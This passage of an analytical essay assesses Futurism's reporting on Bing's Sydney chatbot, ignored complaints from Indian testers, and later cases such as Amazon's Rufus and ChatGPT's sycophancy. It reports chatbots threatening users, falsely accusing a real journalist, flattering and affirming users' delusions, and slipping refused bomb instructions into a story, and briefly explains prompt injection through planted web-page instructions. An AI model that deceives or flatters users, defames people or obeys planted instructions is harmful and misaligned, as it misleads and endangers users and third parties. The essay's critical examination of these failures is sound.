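It also matters whether the chatbot harms the user or someone else. If Moore asks for a tyrant and Copilot insults her, she can laugh it off. But Edwards was not part of the conversation in which Bing's chatbot called him a liar and a fraud, so nothing Corfield typed could make the accusation fair to Edwards. Other people are also at risk when a user provokes a chatbot into giving out dangerous information. Hyrum Anderson, who has written a book on attacks against machine learning systems, told Davalos and Bass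 that a chatbot might refuse a request for bomb-making instructions and then include them in a story.

Someone other than the user can also provoke a chatbot. Because Bing's chatbot read web pages, a stranger could plant instructions on a page and wait for a user to ask about it, perhaps just for a summary. Davalos and Bass note that researchers had already shown in 2023 how this technique, called prompt injection, could enable fraud and phishing.

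## Did the failures show that chatbots were released too early?

Futurism's case against the release of Bing's chatbot is scattered over several articles, usually in the last few paragraphs. In the article on the chatbot alter egos that Ben Thompson encountered, Futurism argued that such chatbots could not tell truth from fiction and were therefore unlikely to replace search engines "any time soon, at least for anything important." The invented earnings figures in Microsoft's launch demonstration support this argument. Futurism also quoted Thompson calling the chatbot "incredibly ill-suited to being a search engine," but this is weaker support, because the reason he gives in the quoted passage is that Sydney's personality fascinated him and search was "an irritant."

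In the article on the sentience loop, Futurism compared chatbots to self-driving cars. Developers had made great progress on the cars, but the last step to near-perfect reliability was proving much harder, as Tesla had found with its "Full Self-Driving" software. Futurism expected building a useful and perfectly behaved chatbot to be "a Sisyphean task," with many more freakouts along the way. The comparison is helpful only up to a point, because a car that crashes once in a thousand trips is too dangerous to drive itself, while a chatbot that gets one answer in a thousand wrong can still be useful to someone who checks.

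Tangermann worried more about the people the chatbot named. He wrote that even an empty threat "crosses a line" when it names a specific person, no matter who or what makes it, because it might set off a mob. He asked whether the technology's benefits outweighed "the absolute mess the AI is creating." Harrison Dupré thought the false accusation against Benj Edwards came from a problem "far more fundamental" than a surface glitch, and doubted that Microsoft and OpenAI could fix it soon.

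The writers also enjoyed the chatbot. Futurism called it "seriously entertaining" in the piece on alter egos and said of the new examples, "we seriously can't get enough of them." Harrison Dupré found its unhinged side "sometimes pretty funny." Tangermann assured readers that the chatbot would not come to life like the killer doll in the film *M3GAN*. The sentience article is equivocal about consciousness, but it has a similar line about the chatbot not escaping its "browser prison."

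Only some of these arguments support a delay. If a language model produces false statements because it works by prediction, a few more months of testing would not have fixed the problem, so this is an argument against putting such a model in a search engine at all. Threats and insults are a better reason to wait, if Microsoft could have found and reduced them before the launch.

### The complaints from India

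Microsoft had a chance to find the failures. On November 23, 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney. Gupta wrote that it became rude after a comparison with a robot named Sofia. When Gupta mentioned reporting the chatbot, it replied, "You are alone and powerless. You are irrelevant and doomed" (Mollman, 2023, *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*). Willison's *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* quotes another reply: "I do not learn or change from your feedback."

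A transcript dated December 5 resembles the later quarrel over *Avatar*. The chatbot insisted that Parag Agrawal still ran Twitter. When the user answered that Elon Musk now owned it, the chatbot accused the user of spreading disinformation.

Ben Schmidt, who works at the mapping firm Nomic, spotted the thread in February 2023. Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of current AI, publicized it in *What did they know, and when did they know it?* (2023), where Futurism found it. In *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*, Al-Sibai warned that Futurism could not verify the transcripts. Fortune could not confirm Gupta's either. But the complaints are unlikely to imitate the February screenshots, since they are more than two months older and already use the chatbot's code name. Al-Sibai got the order of events slightly wrong, placing the tests shortly after ChatGPT's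 release, although the first complaint came before it.

Parakhin had at first denied that there was any such warning, writing on Twitter on February 19 that Microsoft had received "literally zero negative feedback" of the kind. Matsakis (2023) reported in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* that Parakhin later conceded the team seemed to have overlooked some complaints. The complaint on the forum was easy to overlook because the customer service representative who replied did not understand it and asked whether it was about Bing.

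Microsoft then told Futurism that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature "based on earlier models," which it had begun testing more than a year before. Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Admits to Testing Deranged Bing AI Long Before Officially Launching It* treated this as an admission about the tests in India. The quoted statement does not mention India, though Microsoft told Matsakis that it had started testing there in late 2020. Digital Trends received the same statement as Futurism.

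Al-Sibai concluded that Microsoft had not heeded its testers in time, which is fair. The complaint that Microsoft let the chatbot misbehave "for weeks" before seriously stepping in is exaggerated, because Microsoft capped the length of conversations ten days after the launch.

How much warning Microsoft had depends partly on which model the Indian users were talking to. In June 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022, which some OpenAI employees believed contained an unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft ran the test without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. A Microsoft spokesperson, Frank Shaw, replied that the tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, according to the New York Times report that the NZ Herald reprinted.

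Microsoft later reversed itself and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, after The New Yorker published an investigation in April 2026, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026). Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that Microsoft deployed the model there before the safety board had evaluated it. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* recounts that Campbell did not think the model posed a huge risk, but wanted the companies to set a precedent of following their own safety process.

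This evidence doesn't prove that GPT-4 wrote the replies to Gupta, because Microsoft had also tested older models in India. If GPT-4 did write them, users had reported nearly the same product for insulting them, eleven weeks before the launch. If an older model wrote them, the reports were a weaker warning, but they still concerned a chatbot with the same name and a similar purpose.

In either case, Microsoft could have launched with short conversations and lengthened them gradually, which is roughly what it ended up doing. A cap might not have prevented brief quarrels like the one about *Avatar*, but it would have ruled out two-hour sessions like Kevin Roose's. The lack of this simple precaution is the best reason to think the launch was premature, but it is a narrower complaint than saying nobody should have released such a chatbot at all.

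### Was the press the bigger problem?

Some critics were more annoyed by the coverage than by the chatbot. Pirate Wires (2023) complained that most of the popular Sydney screenshots were "crudely cut, impossible to corroborate, or both," and called Roose's article "AI hysteria." On the same day, Molloy (2023), in *Your Chatbot Isn't Your New Best Friend (And Never Will Be)*, called it irresponsible for news organizations to publish stories pretending that chatbots are sentient. Both were criticizing the New York Times, but their complaints could also apply to Futurism.

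Just one of Futurism's seven exchanges came from an anonymous post, so the complaint that it used dubious screenshots is only partly fair. The complaint that Futurism cut parts of the exchanges is fairer, because it omitted some of the chatbot's refusals to harm anyone.

Futurism's language is harder to defend. Harrison Dupré wrote that the chatbot "angrily fumed" and "raged," and Tangermann described it as ready to take revenge on "its manipulative captors." Al-Sibai repeated the nickname "ChatBPD," a play on borderline personality disorder, and compared Microsoft's fixes to brain surgery. The chatbot had called Edwards "the enemy," so Harrison Dupré had some basis for using that word. But Tangermann put "Specific Human Enemies" in a headline without quoting any reply in which the chatbot used the term.

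Much of this is obviously joking, but it encourages readers to wonder what the chatbot wanted. It would be more useful to ask why Microsoft's product could produce a false accusation about a real person. An accusation with no anger behind it would damage Edwards's reputation just as much, so the argument about release can be made without attributing human motives to the chatbot.

Another valid objection is that a few screenshots cannot show how often a chatbot fails. Futurism sometimes wrote as if they could. It described the chatbot as "generally being extremely unstable," and Tangermann claimed that it "doesn't take much" to make it lash out at Kevin Liu or Marvin von Hagen. Seven conversations are not enough to support either statement. Microsoft could estimate the rate, but the 71% approval figure it published measured whether users liked the answers, not how often the chatbot turned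 hostile.

Even a low failure rate would not have settled whether the chatbots were released too early. If one conversation in 10,000 turned hostile, a service handling a million conversations a day would produce 100 hostile ones daily. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the conversations are and who gets hurt.

Microsoft's main defense was that a preview exists to find such faults. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, told Roose that they would be "impossible to discover in the lab." Yusuf Mehdi made the same argument to Axios, and *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes his remark as an example of testing "in the wild." Scott and Mehdi may well be right that laboratory tests are not enough, but ordinary users in India had already found the hostility outside the lab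 and reported it, and Microsoft missed the reports.

Futurism was also inconsistent about how limited the preview was. It described the chatbot as available to "a select group of the public" in one article and to "pretty much anybody willing to jump through Microsoft's hoops" in another. Microsoft soon widened access, which left little time to learn from the first group of users. Fortune's *Despite strange A.I. behavior and major fixes* (2023) reports that the company was already bringing the chatbot to phones on February 22, five days after announcing the cap.

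Matsakis argued that companies need not withdraw a chatbot whenever it misbehaves, but should be open about its faults and how they made it. This middle position fits the evidence well. Microsoft did not initially disclose the tests in India, even though transparency was one of its principles for responsible AI. The company's president, Brad Smith, had said that its researchers, policy experts and engineers studied the potential harms together before the launch. That may be true, but it makes the company's failure to catch the complaints more embarrassing.

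As for hysteria, Futurism's headlines were more alarming than its claims. It mostly made the modest claims that the threats were empty, the chatbot was not alive, and its answers were unreliable. Tangermann went furthest when he questioned whether the benefits were worth the trouble, but he hardly discussed the benefits beyond saying that the chatbot could summarize a webpage with "seriously mixed results."

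### Later reporting by Futurism

Two years later, Christian and Maggie Harrison Dupré made the argument about release more directly in an article about Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. Futurism's *More from Maggie Harrison Dupré* lists the article under both their names, close to stories about that year's Super Bowl, so it probably dates from February 2025.

The writers tested Rufus by posing as a person threatening suicide. It offered encouragement and often gave a crisis line number, but the number was frequently wrong, sometimes with too many digits. In one conversation it gave the correct number, 988, and then immediately recommended products that a shop worker would have had good reason not to sell to a suicidal customer.

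Futurism called this an example of "well-resourced companies releasing poorly tested products, even when they have glaring issues." This joint statement is the closest Christian has come to publishing a view on when companies should release chatbots. The article is better evidence than most of the Bing coverage because the writers ran the tests themselves, quoted several of their questions and got a response from the company. They did not say how many times they tried, so "frequently" is hard to interpret.

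Amazon confirmed that it had red-teamed Rufus, meaning that testers had looked for vulnerabilities before launch. Calling it "poorly tested" is therefore a judgment about the quality of that testing, and a reasonable one, since asking a shopping assistant about suicide is not an obscure test. Soon after Futurism got in touch, Rufus began frequently giving what looked like a prewritten message with the right number. When questions followed talk of suicide, it also stopped recommending the products the writers had flagged, but it still recommended some other dangerous ones. As with Bing, the company made improvements quickly once a problem became public, which suggests that it could have made them earlier.

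Harrison Dupré's June 2025 investigation covered a more serious problem. It described people who became obsessed with ChatGPT and developed severe delusions, which the chatbot often affirmed and elaborated. Al-Sibai retells one of the cases in *ChatGPT Is Telling People With Psychiatric Problems to Go Off Their Meds*. A woman said her sister had managed schizophrenia with medication for years, then stopped taking it after ChatGPT told her the diagnosis was wrong. Ragy Girgis, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, called this the "greatest danger" he could imagine the technology posing to someone with a mental illness. OpenAI replied that it had built in safeguards and was working to recognize sensitive situations better.

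In a follow-up, Futurism reported that some people had been jailed or committed to psychiatric care against their will after becoming fixated on ChatGPT. Slashdot's *People Are Being Committed After Spiraling Into 'ChatGPT Psychosis'* reproduces part of the article, including accounts from spouses, parents and a San Francisco psychiatrist. Futurism had not done this kind of original reporting on Bing.

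Bing's chatbot had argued with users who were right. ChatGPT later had the opposite problem and agreed with users who were badly wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT extremely sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Users are less likely to complain about such a chatbot because it is much more pleasant than Sydney.

Interviews with relatives can't establish how often this happens or whether ChatGPT caused the delusions, since someone who is already becoming ill may start spending more time with a chatbot. According to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, considered troubling cases rare. He thought they were more likely in people with existing mental health problems but could also happen to others. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* urges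 similar caution about suicides, whose causes are poorly understood. Still, telling someone with schizophrenia that the diagnosis is wrong is dangerous, regardless of what caused the delusion.

### Lawsuits and false answers in 2026

In November 2025, two advocacy groups filed seven lawsuits in California on behalf of people they said chatbots had harmed. The suits allege that OpenAI knowingly released a later model, GPT-4o, too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative," in the words of a press release quoted in MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025).

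Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and that month a coalition of 42 state attorneys general demanded information from the company. Uko wrote in Tom's Hardware that the demand was an information-gathering exercise, not a finding of wrongdoing. On October 14, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to win users' trust by being agreeable, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI responded that no system can be perfect and that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections," including parental controls.

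These are allegations, and they only partly match the 2023 debate. According to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026), the eight states are suing under consumer protection laws and accuse OpenAI of deceiving people as well as hurting them. A company could be honest about releasing an unfinished product, or exaggerate the safety of a well-tested one.

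False answers are also still common. *Google Gemini Implicated in User Suicide and Mass Misinformation, Prompts Safeguards* (2026), an April entry in an OECD incident database, refers to findings that Google's AI-written search summaries produce millions of incorrect answers per hour. That figure calls for some caution because the entry is itself an AI-generated summary of news reports. It is also a count rather than an error rate, and Google handles so many searches that its summaries could be right most of the time and still produce millions of mistakes.

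### Which predictions held

Futurism was right that there would be more freakouts. Microsoft's Copilot had one in February 2024, a year after Sydney's. Harrison Dupré was half right to doubt a quick fix. The hostility mostly subsided within months, but chatbots still state falsehoods confidently.

The "Sisyphean task" prediction was also only partly right. Nobody has built a perfectly behaved chatbot, but many people find the existing ones useful. Madhyamam put ChatGPT's monthly users at around 180 million in India alone.

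Tangermann's prediction that Microsoft's window of opportunity was closing did not come true. Microsoft kept the chatbot, renamed it and put it in more products. He also thought Bing's chatbot had a good chance of further eroding people's trust in the technology. That is hard to judge, because people can use a chatbot every day and still distrust it, and any distrust in 2026 has many causes besides Sydney.

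Futurism's least accurate prediction was about search. It expected that chatbots would not replace search engines for anything important because they could not tell truth from fiction. But Google put AI-written answers into its own search results, and some of them contained errors.
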